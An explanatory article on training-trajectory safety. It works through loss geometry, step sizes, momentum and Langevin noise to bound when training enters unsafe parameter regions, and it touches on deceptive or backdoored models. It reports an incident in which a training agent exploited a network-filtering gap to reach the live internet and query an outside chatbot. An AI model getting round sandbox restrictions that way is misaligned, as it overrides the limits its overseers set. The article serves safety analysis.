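# When training passes through unsafe regions: how loss geometry shapes the path

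## What it means for training to pass through an unsafe region

A training trajectory is the sequence of parameter settings that a model passes through during training. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, which range from two in a textbook example to billions in a large language model. Each setting is a working model that somebody could copy and run. So even a training run that ends at a safe model can pass through settings whose behaviour would be unacceptable in a finished product. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the function that training minimises, the size and randomness of the steps, the starting point, and where the unsafe settings lie.

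### Loss, gradient and noise

Write Q for a setting of all d parameters, which makes Q a point in d-dimensional space. The loss J(Q) is a single number for how badly the model with those parameters does at its training task. The gradient ∇J(Q) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent takes repeated steps the other way:

Qₖ₊₁ = Qₖ − h ∇J(Qₖ)

Here k counts the steps and h is the step size, also known as the learning rate. As h shrinks towards zero and the number of steps grows to match, the broken line of steps turns into a smooth curve, the gradient flow:

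dQₜ/dt = −∇J(Qₜ)

Time t in this equation is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, not clock time.

Curvature is how fast the slope changes. The second derivatives of J form the Hessian matrix, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. A loss is convex if no eigenvalue is negative anywhere, which rules out separate valleys with ridges between them. A convex loss is strongly convex if every eigenvalue is at least some m > 0 everywhere, and smooth if no eigenvalue exceeds some L anywhere. The condition number κ = L/m is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

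A bowl with two parameters makes this concrete:

J(x, y) = ½(x² + 25y²)

The curvature is 1 along x and 25 along y, so m = 1, L = 25 and κ = 25. The bowl is a long valley, and each sublevel set (all the settings with loss at or below a given value) is a filled ellipse five times as long as it is wide. If gradient flow starts at (10, 2), where the loss is 100, the two coordinates shrink separately, x as 10e^(−t) and y as 2e^(−25t). By t = 0.2, y has fallen to about 0.01 while x is still above 8. The run therefore drops almost straight to the valley floor, then moves slowly along it toward the minimum at (0, 0).

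Large models do not train on the exact gradient, because computing it would take a pass over all the data at every step. They use a minibatch, a small random sample of the data, and the sample's gradient differs from the true one by an error εₖ that averages to zero:

Qₖ₊₁ = Qₖ − h (∇J(Qₖ) + εₖ)

The usual idealisation of this noise is Langevin dynamics, the model that Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding Unsafe Sets When Training with Langevin Dynamics*, adopts:

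dQₜ = −∇J(Qₜ) dt + σ dWₜ

W is Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter whose strength is set by σ. On a computer, this becomes gradient descent with fresh Gaussian noise of size √h·σ added at each step. Real minibatch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, but σ is the same in every direction, and Oberman does not resolve this difference. He also treats strong convexity as a description of fine-tuning or late training inside one valley, since the full loss landscape of a neural network is not strongly convex.

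### The failure set

To speak of an unsafe region one needs a rule that sorts parameter settings into safe and unsafe. An alarm function a(Q) provides it: a number, zero or more, that measures how badly the model with parameters Q behaves. The failure set is then

A = {Q : a(Q) > α}

for a chosen threshold α. For a model that writes code, a(Q) might be the share of its programs that contain a known security hole. Oberman gives hidden backdoors and deceptive behaviour as further candidates. On paper a(Q) is simply given. In practice somebody has to estimate it by running tests on the model, and the estimate covers only what the tests cover. In July 2026 the company OpenAI reported in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had turned up failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations did not capture.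 An alarm function built from those evaluations would have placed such a model on the safe side of the line.

Most of the mathematics also assumes an energy gap, meaning that every setting in the failure set has a loss at least a fixed amount above the minimum. Oberman writes this as J(Q) ≥ ψ(a(Q)) for an increasing function ψ with ψ(0) = 0, so triggering the alarm adds at least ψ(α) to the loss. He presents this explicitly as a hypothesis. A deceptive model that scores well on the training task violates it, so no argument based on the loss alone can exclude such a model.

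Even where the energy gap holds, it protects the endpoint much better than the path. If the unsafe region in the earlier bowl is a disc of radius 0.5 centred on (5, 0), every setting in it has a loss above 10, while the minimum has loss 0, so the gap is wide. But the run from (10, 2) starts at a loss of 100 and passes straight through the disc as it moves down the valley floor. If the disc is centred on (0, 1) instead, the loss at its centre is still 12.5, but the run never touches it. Whether the run enters the disc depends on the disc's position relative to the path, which the curvature helps to determine, and can't be predicted from the loss at the centre alone.

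Under Langevin dynamics, noise keeps a run on a strongly convex loss moving even at the end of training, and its probability density at Q settles to one proportional to exp(−2J(Q)/σ²). The equilibrium mass is the share of this distribution inside the failure set. With σ = 1, the disc at (5, 0) has an equilibrium mass below one in ten billion, but a run starting from (10, 2) still has to pass it on the way to the minimum. Oberman calls the resulting temporary rise in probability transient swelling.

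### Inside now, ever inside, inside for how long

"Training is unlikely to pass through the failure set" could refer to at least three quantities. The occupancy probability, P(Qₜ ∈ A), is the chance that the run is inside the set at a given time t. The entry probability is the chance that it is inside at least once before a given time. The third quantity is the total time the run spends inside, across all its visits.

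For the noise-free run from (10, 2) and the disc at (5, 0), all three can be computed exactly. The run enters the disc at about t = 0.60 and leaves at about t = 0.80. At t = 1, the occupancy probability is zero, the entry probability is one, and the time spent inside is 0.2.

Even without noise, a run can be certain to enter the unsafe region although the occupancy probability is small at every time. If each run starts on the valley floor at a random x between 6 and 120, with the logarithm of x uniformly distributed, every run slides through the disc, so the entry probability is one. Each visit lasts 0.2 units of time and the arrivals are spread evenly over about 3 units, so at most 7% of runs are inside at any moment. Widening the range of starting points makes this fraction arbitrarily small, while the entry probability stays at one.

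The expected time inside, by contrast, follows directly from the occupancy probability. Up to time T it equals

∫₀ᵀ P(Qₜ ∈ A) dt

so a ceiling of p on the occupancy probability puts a ceiling of pT on the expected time inside. The same quantity also equals the entry probability multiplied by the average time inside among the runs that enter. Rearranged, this shows exactly what is missing. To turn a bound on occupancy into a bound on entry, one must also know that a run which enters stays for a while. Fast crossings break the inference, and a noisy path can dip into a set for an arbitrarily short moment.

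For a run with finitely many steps there is a crude way round: the entry probability is at most the sum of the occupancy probabilities over all the steps. Over 100,000 steps, a ceiling of one in a million per step gives an entry probability of at most 10%. A ceiling of one in ten thousand per step adds up to 10, and a probability cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is empty. (The inference in the other direction is free. If a run is unlikely ever to enter, it is unlikely to be inside at any particular moment.)

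Oberman opens by asking whether a run ever enters a bad region, but he then bounds the probability that the run is in that region at each time. He distinguishes his result from the literature on hitting times, which studies when a run first reaches a given set. A guarantee that is "uniform in time" in this sense applies to each moment separately. It is weaker than a guarantee that the run never enters the region, though the two are easy to confuse.

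### Why the path matters when the endpoint is safe

If nobody touched a model until training was over, only the last setting would count. That is not how developers work.

Developers save and use checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at intermediate steps. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend attacking the company's own sandboxes (sealed environments for running models) with "checkpoints from frontier training runs". The guidelines also ask that a developer be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as data generation and grading, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. A bad checkpoint that grades another model's answers can pass on its faults even after its own training run has left the unsafe region. For checkpoints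 saved on a fixed schedule, the occupancy probability is the right quantity to use. If each of twenty checkpoints has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is at most 2%.

Training can also stop early, because the budget runs out or something goes wrong, and the final model is then whatever setting the run had reached. If the stopping time is unrelated to the model's behaviour, the probability that this model is in the unsafe region is again the occupancy probability at that time. This no longer holds when engineers stop the run because the model misbehaved, since a run stopped for that reason is more likely to be in the unsafe region.

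The last reason is the newest and probably the most important. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. When the tasks involve tools such as code execution or web search, the model acts on real computers at every step of training. Even a short time in the failure set can then do lasting damage, which is not undone if the model is safe by the end of training. Both the probability of entering the failure set and the time spent inside it therefore matter.

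An OpenAI run on 20 September 2026 is a public example. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026), a Press Trust of India report, describes an agent on a search task that was supposed to have no access to the live internet. When its searches failed, the agent found a gap in the network filtering and used it to question an outside chatbot. The run did not halt automatically as expected, and staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but it paused other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models and said it would not resume training this one.

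Press accounts differ on what prompted the pause. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), links it to incidents on federal websites over the summer and does not mention the September run. The September run is the better-supported explanation because Business Standard quotes OpenAI directly. Training resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) in The Straits Times.

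OpenAI said that the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour", so the behaviour was visible to the loss, in the sense used above, and it happened anyway. A penalty changes the parameters after the model has acted, so it cannot undo the action.

The incident shows a model acting badly during training, but it doesn't show that the run crossed a mapped region of parameter space. The published account gives no alarm function and no measurements from checkpoints before and after the incident. Even with a known threshold, a single bad action would not establish that the model was in the failure set. Suppose a(Q) is the chance of a serious violation per task and the threshold is one in a thousand. A model with a chance of one in ten thousand is outside the failure set, but it will still produce about ten violations over 100,000 training tasks. The agent of 20 September may therefore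 have come from an unsafe part of the trajectory, or from a part that would count as safe under any reasonable threshold.

Eight days later OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An argument for deployment concerns one finished model, but an argument for continuing a run has to cover parameter settings that do not exist yet. This is why a bound that holds at every time t, like the one used in a proposed safety case for a system named Scientist AI, now matters in practice.

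OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. IT之家 reports that the more immediate guidelines include giving several senior managers each a veto over a run, and pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. On that wording, the automatic pause would not have covered the two and a half hours in September after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

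By November, OpenAI was relying more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because alignment is "less certain" at that stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Sandboxing limits what a model can do while its parameters are in an unsafe region, but not how often training enters one.

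## Descent without noise on a convex loss

It is easiest to work out how often training enters an unsafe region when the loss is convex and every step follows the exact gradient. These idealised conditions put two firm limits on where the parameters can go, which make it easy to see what larger steps and momentum change.

Throughout this section, the loss J is convex with curvature at most L, Q* is a setting that minimises J, and the step size h is strictly between 0 and 2/L. A dot between two vectors is their inner product, which is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees.

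### The loss never rises and the distance never grows

Suppose a step v takes the run from Q to Q + v. The slope of the loss along the way starts at ∇J(Q)·v. Since the curvature is at most L, the slope has grown by at most Lt|v|² after a fraction t of the step. Adding up the slope over the whole step gives the descent lemma:

J(Q + v) ≤ J(Q) + ∇J(Q)·v + (L/2)|v|²

A gradient step is v = −h∇J(Qₖ), and putting this into the lemma gives

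J(Qₖ₊₁) ≤ J(Qₖ) − h(1 − hL/2)|∇J(Qₖ)|²

The bracket is positive exactly when h < 2/L, so the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. Garrigos and Gower (2023) give this proof, which does not use convexity, in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*.

The claim about distance does need convexity. Write g for the gradient at Q. A step of size 1/L from Q lowers the loss by at least |g|²/2L, and no setting has a loss below J(Q*), so

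J(Q) − J(Q*) ≥ |g|²/2L

Now take the setting Z = Q* + g/L. The gradient at Q* is zero, so by the descent lemma J(Z) is at most J(Q*) + |g|²/2L. A convex loss also lies above each of its tangent planes, and the plane at Q makes J(Z) at least J(Q) + g·(Q* − Q) + |g|²/L. Combining the two estimates of J(Z) with the inequality above gives

g·(Q − Q*) ≥ |g|²/L

Garrigos and Gower prove this for any pair of points, under the name co-coercivity. The rest is one line of algebra. Expanding the square of the new distance,

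|Qₖ₊₁ − Q*|² = |Qₖ − Q*|² − 2h g·(Qₖ − Q*) + h²|g|² ≤ |Qₖ − Q*|² − h(2/L − h)|g|²

and the last term is again negative for every h below 2/L.

If the loss has several minimisers, the distance to each of them never grows. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property Fejér monotone, and *Full Convergence of Regularized Methods for Unconstrained Optimization* (2025) describes the property as a common tool for proving convergence. *Scaled Relative Graph* (2019) proves that on a strongly convex loss the distance shrinks exponentially for every step size in the same range.

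*Convexity of Optimization Curves* (Le, 2025) shows that the bound on curvature needs to hold only on the sublevel set of the starting loss, because the run never leaves that set. Dropping convexity matters more, because in a hook-shaped valley a run can go downhill all the way and still spend a long time moving away from the minimiser.

### Which failure sets are out of reach

With any step size below 2/L, the run stays inside both the sublevel set of the starting loss and the ball centered at Q* that has the starting point on its surface. It therefore cannot reach a failure set that lies entirely outside the overlap of these two regions.

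Each region excludes some points that the other allows. On the bowl J = ½(x² + 25y²), a run from (10, 2) starts with a loss of 100, at a distance of 10.2 from the minimum. It can't reach (12, 0), where the loss is only 72, because that point is 12 from the minimum. It also can't reach (0, 3), which is only 3 from the minimum, because the loss there is 112.5. The run therefore can't enter a failure set around either point if the set is small enough.

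Both regions shrink as the run goes on. Once the loss is below the lowest loss in the failure set, the run can never enter that set again, so a convergence rate gives the last step at which a visit is possible. Garrigos and Gower prove that on a strongly convex loss, with h at most 1/L, each step multiplies the excess loss J(Qₖ) − J(Q*) by at most 1 − hm. In the bowl with h = 0.04, that factor is 0.96. The lowest loss in the disc of radius 0.5 around (5, 0) is 10.1, so the run is guaranteed to be outside the disc from step 57 onwards. The actual run is inside at steps 15 to 19, so the guarantee is about three times too cautious, but it needs only the starting loss, the curvature bounds and the size of the energy gap.

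Inside the overlap, convexity alone rules out very few paths. *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow* (2019) recalls that some convex losses on the plane have gradient-flow paths that spiral around the minimum infinitely many times. Gradient-flow paths on a convex loss must also be self-contracted, meaning that the run gets closer to every later point of its path, not just to the endpoint. Conversely, according to *Self-contracted curves are gradient flows of convex functions* (2018), every sufficiently smooth curve with a strong version of this property is the gradient-flow path of some convex loss. For example, a path can swing part of the way round the minimiser, getting slightly closer all the time, and then run straight in, so knowing only that the loss is convex is not enough to predict from which side the run will arrive.

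Knowing the condition number κ helps. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives a stronger form of co-coercivity for losses with curvature between m and L:

g·(Q − Q*) ≥ (mL/(m + L))|Q − Q*|² + |g|²/(m + L)

Dividing by |g||Q − Q*| and taking the worst case over |g| bounds the angle θ between the direction of descent and the straight line to the minimiser:

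cos θ ≥ 2√κ/(κ + 1)

At κ = 1 the angle is zero and the path is a straight line. At κ = 10 the angle can reach 55 degrees, and at κ = 1000 it can reach 86 degrees, so the run may move almost perpendicular to the direction of the minimum.

For gradient flow, this also limits how far the path can turn around the minimiser as it approaches. The turn, in radians, is at most (κ − 1)/(2√κ) times the logarithm of the ratio of starting distance to current distance. With a condition number κ of 10, the run cannot reach the side of the minimiser directly opposite its start until it has covered 89% of the distance to the minimiser. On any loss with this condition number, gradient flow therefore cannot reach a failure set that lies on that side and is farther from the minimiser than 11% of the starting distance.

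### A condition on the boundary

The limits so far use the loss and ignore the alarm function. Bringing the alarm in gives a sharper test. Along gradient flow the alarm changes at the rate

da(Qₜ)/dt = ∇a(Qₜ)·dQₜ/dt = −∇a(Qₜ)·∇J(Qₜ)

A run that starts outside the failure set has to pass through the boundary, where a(Q) = α, to get in. If

∇a(Q)·∇J(Q) ≥ 0 at every point of the boundary

then the alarm is not rising at any point where the run could cross, and the run stays out. When the inner product is strictly positive this is clear at once, since a run that touches the boundary is already on its way back. The borderline case of zero takes more care. A classical result on differential equations, Nagumo's theorem, covers it as long as the loss is smooth and ∇a does not vanish on the boundary.

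The condition requires that descending the loss does not increase the alarm. Any alarm that increases with the loss satisfies it, because the two gradients point the same way. The half-plane of settings with y < −0.5 also satisfies it on any loss of the form ½(x² + κy²). Here a = −y, so ∇a = (0, −1). The loss gradient is ∇J = (x, κy), and the inner product of the two on the boundary is κ/2.

A bounded failure set, however, can never pass, because gradient flow from some point outside the set will enter it. On a convex loss, the highest loss over the set, edge included, is reached at some point on the boundary. Moving uphill from that point leads out of the set, since the set contains nothing higher, so moving downhill leads in. Gradient flow that starts just above that point therefore enters the set. The only exception is a set made up entirely of minimisers, which the energy gap rules out.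 The result holds for every bounded region, however high its loss and whatever the curvature.

For bounded sets, safety depends on where the run starts. A developer with one starting point needs to check the condition only on the part of the boundary that lies in the overlap of the sublevel set and the ball. The condition can then hold for a failure set that straddles the edge of the sublevel set, but not for one that lies entirely within the overlap. In that case, the developer has to follow the path itself or change the descent rule so that the condition holds.

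### Two discs and two curvatures

Let J = ½(x² + κy²) and start gradient flow at (1, 1). Then x = e^(−t) and y = e^(−κt), so the path is the curve

y = x^κ

At κ = 1, the path is the diagonal from (1, 1) to the origin. At κ = 10, it drops steeply, then moves slowly along the x-axis.

At κ = 1, the run passes through the centre of a disc of radius 0.2 at (0.5, 0.5) and spends 0.58 units of time inside it. At κ = 10, the path stays at least 0.42 from the centre, so it misses the disc by at least 0.22.

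The result reverses for a disc of radius 0.1 centred at (0.5, 0). The diagonal path misses it, passing 0.35 from its centre. At κ = 10, y has already fallen to 0.001 when x reaches 0.5, so the path crosses the disc almost along a diameter and spends 0.41 units of time inside.

Both discs lie inside the sublevel set and the ball at both values of κ, so the two general limits don't rule out any of the four cases. The effect of a high condition number on safety depends on where the failure set lies. A high condition number sends the run down to the valley floor early, which is dangerous if the failure set lies there and harmless if it lies on the slope.

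### Steps that jump across the valley

With larger steps the run can reach places that gradient flow never visits, even though both limits still hold.

Keep κ = 10 and the start at (1, 1). The largest curvature is L = 10, so any step below 0.2 is within the range of the proofs. With h = 0.19, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.19 = 0.81 and y by 1 − 1.9 = −0.9:

xₖ = 0.81^k, yₖ = (−0.9)^k

The run jumps from one wall of the valley to the other and back. Let the failure set be the half-plane y < −0.5. The boundary condition holds there, so gradient flow from (1, 1) never enters. The discrete run does so three times:

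| Step | x | y | Loss | In the failure set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.50 | no |
| 1 | 0.81 | −0.90 | 4.38 | yes |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 3.50 | no |
| 3 | 0.53 | −0.73 | 2.80 | yes |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 2.25 | no |
| 5 | 0.35 | −0.59 | 1.80 | yes |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 1.45 | no |
| 7 | 0.23 | −0.48 | 1.17 | no |

The boundary condition does not protect the discrete run because it concerns the direction of travel at the boundary, and a long step can jump over the boundary. The bound on turning also fails. In one step, the run turns 93 degrees around the minimiser while its distance from the minimiser shrinks only from 1.41 to 1.21. Gradient flow could turn at most 13 degrees over the same decrease in distance.

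Both general limits still hold, and one of them rules out any further visit to the half-plane from step 7 on. By then the loss is 1.17, and the lowest loss anywhere in the half-plane is 1.25.

On a quadratic loss, descent can jump across the valley once the step size h exceeds 1/L, here 0.1. Each step multiplies the coordinate along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − hλ. Below 1/L all these factors are positive, so each coordinate shrinks towards zero without changing sign. Jumps are therefore possible in the upper half of the range of step sizes that guarantee descent, and choosing a step size by checking that the loss keeps falling doesn't prevent them.

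### What a loss curve reveals about the path

Developers watch the loss during training, so it would be convenient if an unsafe detour showed up in the loss curve. One possible sign is a change in the curve's shape. A loss curve usually flattens over time, with each drop smaller than the one before, so the curve is itself convex.

*Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani, 2025) proves that gradient descent on a convex, L-smooth loss produces a convex loss curve for every step size up to 1.75/L. Between 1.75/L and 2/L, the loss still falls at every step, but the curve need not be convex. The paper's counterexample is a loss in one parameter that equals ½x² up to x = 1 and x − ½ beyond it, so L = 1. Starting at x = −1.8 with a step size of 1.9, gradient descent moves to 1.62 and then to −0.28. The loss goes from 1.62 to 1.12 to 0.04, and the curve is not convex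 because the second drop is about twice the first. The paper also proves that the curve is always convex for gradient flow.

It is tempting to read an irregular curve as a sign of jumping and a regular one as a sign that all is well. The run with step 0.19 refutes the second half. Its step is 1.9/L, well inside the range where irregular curves are possible, and its loss curve is perfectly regular, with drops of 1.12, 0.88, 0.70, 0.55 and so on. Le explains why with a result that he calls folklore. On a quadratic loss the curve is

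J(Qₖ) = ½ Σ λᵢ (1 − hλᵢ)^(2k) qᵢ²

where λᵢ is the curvature along direction i and qᵢ is the starting coordinate. The exponent is even, so a factor of −0.9 contributes exactly as much as a factor of +0.9, and the curve is convex for every step up to 2/L.

Minibatch gradients are always slightly wrong, and these errors can also keep the curve from being convex. Le proves that if the gradient may be off by a fixed percentage, no step size is small enough to guarantee a convex curve, even in one dimension. The curve can fail to be convex if the gradient is 10% too small at one step and 10% too large at the next.

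Symmetry is a simpler reason for caution. With κ = 10, gradient flow from (−1, 1) mirrors the path from (1, 1), and the two runs have the same loss at every moment. The run from (1, 1) crosses the disc at (0.5, 0), while the other never comes near it.

The loss curve does contain information about how far the run has travelled. Along gradient flow the loss falls at the rate |∇J|², and |∇J| is also the speed of the run. The slope of the curve therefore gives the speed, and adding up the speed gives the exact length of the path. For gradient descent there is an inequality in place of the equation, which *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* uses in a proof about large steps:

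J(Qₖ) − J(Qₖ₊₁) ≥ (1/h − L/2)|Qₖ₊₁ − Qₖ|²

A developer can use this to draw a sphere around a saved checkpoint that the next step cannot leave. The sphere's usefulness depends heavily on the step size. From (1, 1) with κ = 10 and h = 0.01, the first drop in loss is 0.96, which limits the move to 0.10. With h = 0.19, the first drop is 1.12, but the limit is 2.06, which is more than the distance to the minimum.

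Barzilai and colleagues also prove that the size of the gradient never grows for any step size up to 2/L. A gradient-flow run therefore never speeds up. This provides the limit on speed that was missing when trying to turn a bound on occupancy into a bound on entry. A run that crosses a failure set along a stretch of length ℓ must stay inside for a time of at least ℓ/|∇J(Q₀)|. For the disc at (5, 0) in the bowl with κ = 25, this gives at least 0.02 units of time. The actual crossing takes 0.2 units because the run has slowed considerably by then.

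If exact gradient descent raises the loss, then the curvature was above 2/h somewhere along that step, and neither of the two limits applies. This is common in neural networks. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) cites experiments in which the sharpness hovers around 2/h while the loss goes up and down but decreases overall.

### Momentum

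Few people train with plain gradient descent, because it is slow when κ is large. On a quadratic loss with κ = 1000, even the best constant step size reduces the error in the slowest direction by only 0.2% per step. Momentum speeds this up by adding a fraction β of the previous move to the next one. Boris Polyak's heavy-ball method, from 1964, is the simplest version:

Qₖ₊₁ = Qₖ − h∇J(Qₖ) + β(Qₖ − Qₖ₋₁)

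The fastest choice of h and β on quadratics reduces the error by a factor of

ρ = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)

per step in the long run. At κ = 1000 this is 0.939, a reduction of 6% per step. In the short run, though, the error can grow, and both limits on the path are lost.

To see how, look at a single curvature direction with curvature λ and coordinate q. Plain descent multiplies q by 1 − hλ. The matrix that does this for all directions at once is symmetric, its eigenvectors are perpendicular, and the error shrinks as long as every factor is smaller than 1 in size. With momentum the next position depends on the last two:

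qₖ₊₁ = (1 + β − hλ)qₖ − βqₖ₋₁

The state of the run is now the pair (qₖ₋₁, qₖ), and the 2 × 2 matrix that updates it is non-normal, so its eigenvectors are not perpendicular. A short state vector can then be the difference of two long vectors along the eigenvectors that almost cancel. Because these shrink at different rates, they stop cancelling, and the state gets longer before it gets shorter.

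In the flattest direction the fastest choice of h and β pushes this to its limit. The two eigenvalues merge into a single value ρ with only one eigenvector, and the solution becomes

qₖ = kρ^(k−1) q₁ − (k − 1)ρ^k q₀

The factor k grows steadily while ρ^k decays slowly. Their product peaks after roughly √κ/2 iterations, at a height proportional to √κ.

Mohammadi, Samuelson and Jovanović (2021), in *Transient growth of accelerated optimization algorithms*, work out the worst case over all starting pairs. The method needs two starting iterates, and they measure the initial error by stacking both:

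initial norm = √(|Q₀ − Q*|² + |Q₁ − Q*|²)

The largest possible ratio of the error at iteration k to this norm is √((k − 1)²ρ^(2k) + k²ρ^(2k−2)). For heavy-ball at κ = 1000, their bounds put the peak between about 7.5 and 9 times the initial norm, after about 15 to 17 iterations. Evaluating the formula gives a peak of 8.25 at iteration 16.

The definition of the norm matters when comparing papers. If both starting iterates are at distance 1 from the minimiser, the initial norm is √2, so a ratio of 8.2 means a distance of 11.6. *Non-monotone Behavior of the Heavy Ball Method* (Danilova, Kulakova and Polyak, 2018) measures against the distance of a single iterate and proves a peak of at least √κ/(2e), which is 5.8 at κ = 1000. This lower bound is consistent with the true value of 11.6 and is about half of it.

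The worst start in the flattest direction has q₀ and q₁ on opposite sides of the minimiser, for instance at −1 and 1. In practice, runs usually start with Q₁ = Q₀, which makes the first move a plain gradient step. This choice removes the peak in the flattest direction because the two terms of the solution then have opposite signs and largely cancel.

It does not help heavy-ball in the sharpest direction. There the merged eigenvalue is −ρ, and a start with q₀ = q₁ = 1 gives

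|qₖ| = kρ^(k−1) + (k − 1)ρ^k

The minus sign has turned the subtraction into an addition, and the peak is back at 11.6. The step size is part of the cause. At κ = 1000 the fastest heavy-ball step is 3.76/L, almost twice the limit for plain descent, and the first iteration moves q from 1 to −2.76. The iterates then swing from side to side with growing amplitude, and from iteration 10 to iteration 26 they stay more than 10 times as far from the minimiser as the starting point. Heavy-ball can therefore reach a failure set at that distance from an ordinary start, while plain descent cannot. This kind of overshoot is easy to notice because the loss rises to 136 times its starting value.

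Yurii Nesterov's accelerated method, from 1983, differs in one respect. It first makes the momentum move and then computes the gradient at the point it has reached:

Qₖ₊₁ = Yₖ − h∇J(Yₖ), where Yₖ = Qₖ + β(Qₖ − Qₖ₋₁)

Along a direction with curvature λ the update is now

qₖ₊₁ = (1 − hλ)((1 + β)qₖ − βqₖ₋₁)

so the factor 1 − hλ acts on the momentum as well as on the position. With the fastest parameters for quadratics at κ = 1000, β is 0.93, but in the sharpest direction the effective weight on the older iterate is only 0.31 in size. The eigenvalues there are −0.96 and 0.32, far apart, and no merged negative eigenvalue exists to turn the subtraction into an addition. The only merged eigenvalue is the positive one in the flattest direction, where an equal start makes the terms cancel. Mohammadi and colleagues check the directions in between as well and prove that, on any convex quadratic, a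 run of Nesterov's method with Q₁ = Q₀ and these parameters is never further from the minimiser than it was at the start.

The guarantee covers only equal starting iterates on quadratic losses. From unequal iterates, Nesterov's method has a higher peak error than heavy-ball, between 13 and 15 times the initial norm at κ = 1000, after 26 to 28 iterations. Unequal iterates could plausibly arise mid-run, when the training data change and the minimiser moves while the momentum carries over. On strongly convex losses that are not quadratic, the bound that Mohammadi and colleagues cite for equal starts still permits an error of √(κ + 1) times the initial norm, or about 32 times at the same κ.

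Smaller settings restore part of what momentum takes away. Danilova and colleagues study heavy-ball with h < 1/L and β ≤ √(1 − hL), and add to the loss a term for the speed of the run, much as one adds kinetic to potential energy:

Vₖ = J(Qₖ) − J(Q*) + ((1 − hL)/2h)|Qₖ − Qₖ₋₁|²

They prove that Vₖ never rises. With equal starting iterates, the speed term in Vₖ starts at zero, so the loss can rise and fall later but never exceeds its starting value. The run therefore stays in the sublevel set, and the proof doesn't need convexity. However, the rule makes convergence much slower. At κ = 1000, the fastest convergence uses a momentum of 0.88, and keeping that momentum under this rule requires a step 17 times smaller. The error in the flattest direction then shrinks by about 0.2% per step, which is no better than plain gradient descent.

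## A noisy run in one dimension

Without noise, every run from a given starting point follows the same path, which either passes through a failure set or doesn't. Noise makes each run take a different path, so we can only work out probabilities in advance. Oberman gives a one-parameter example in which nearly all of these probabilities can be computed by hand.

The loss is J(Q) = Q²/2, the run starts at Q = 10, and the failure set is the interval from 4 to 6. Setting σ = √2 makes the equilibrium distribution the standard normal, since exp(−2J/σ²) is then exp(−Q²/2). The Langevin equation becomes

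dQₜ = −Qₜ dt + √2 dWₜ

which mathematicians call an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

### Where the run is at time t

Multiplying the equation by e^t and collecting terms gives d(e^t Qₜ) = √2 e^t dWₜ. Adding up both sides from time 0 and dividing by e^t,

Qₜ = 10e^(−t) + √2 ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)) dWₛ

The first term is the noise-free path. The second is a weighted sum of independent normal kicks, in which older kicks count for less because the run has had time to slide back from them. Such a sum is itself normal with mean zero. To get its variance, square the weights and integrate, a rule known as the Itô isometry, which Berglund (2021) proves in *Long-time dynamics of stochastic differential equations*:

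2 ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2(t−s)) ds = 1 − e^(−2t)

At time t, the parameter is normally distributed with mean 10e^(−t) and variance 1 − e^(−2t). The occupancy probability is the chance that the parameter is between 4 and 6, which is 3.2 in 100,000 at equilibrium.

| Time | Mean | Standard deviation | Occupancy probability | Multiple of equilibrium mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.79 | 0.63 | 0.2% | 70 |
| 0.50 | 6.07 | 0.80 | 46% | 15,000 |
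| 0.69 (log 2) | 5.00 | 0.87 | 75% | 24,000 |
| 1.00 | 3.68 | 0.93 | 36% | 11,000 |
| 1.50 | 2.23 | 0.97 | 3.5% | 1,100 |
| 2.00 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.4% | 120 |
| 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.02% | 7 |
| 5.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.004% | 1.3 |

At t = log 2, the mean is exactly in the middle of the failure set, which holds three quarters of the probability at that point and almost none at the start or end. The probability peaks slightly earlier, because the distribution is still spreading out, but the peak is less than a tenth of a percentage point higher.

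Oberman puts the swelling at a factor of about 10⁵, but the more exact ratio is about 24,000. His text rounds the equilibrium mass down to 10⁻⁵ from 3 × 10⁻⁵, the value in his figure caption. The rounding overstates the factor roughly fourfold but doesn't affect his argument.

### Why fast convergence does not prevent it

On a strongly convex loss, the distribution of Qₜ approaches equilibrium exponentially fast. Oberman points out that the usual convergence rates still don't rule out an increase in the probability of a rare set, because they measure the distribution as a whole.

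One such measure is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, it falls from 10.05 at the start to 5.00 at t = log 2. Convergence is exactly on schedule at that time, which is also when the failure set [4, 6] contains the most probability. The probability has to pass through that interval to get from 10 to near 0.

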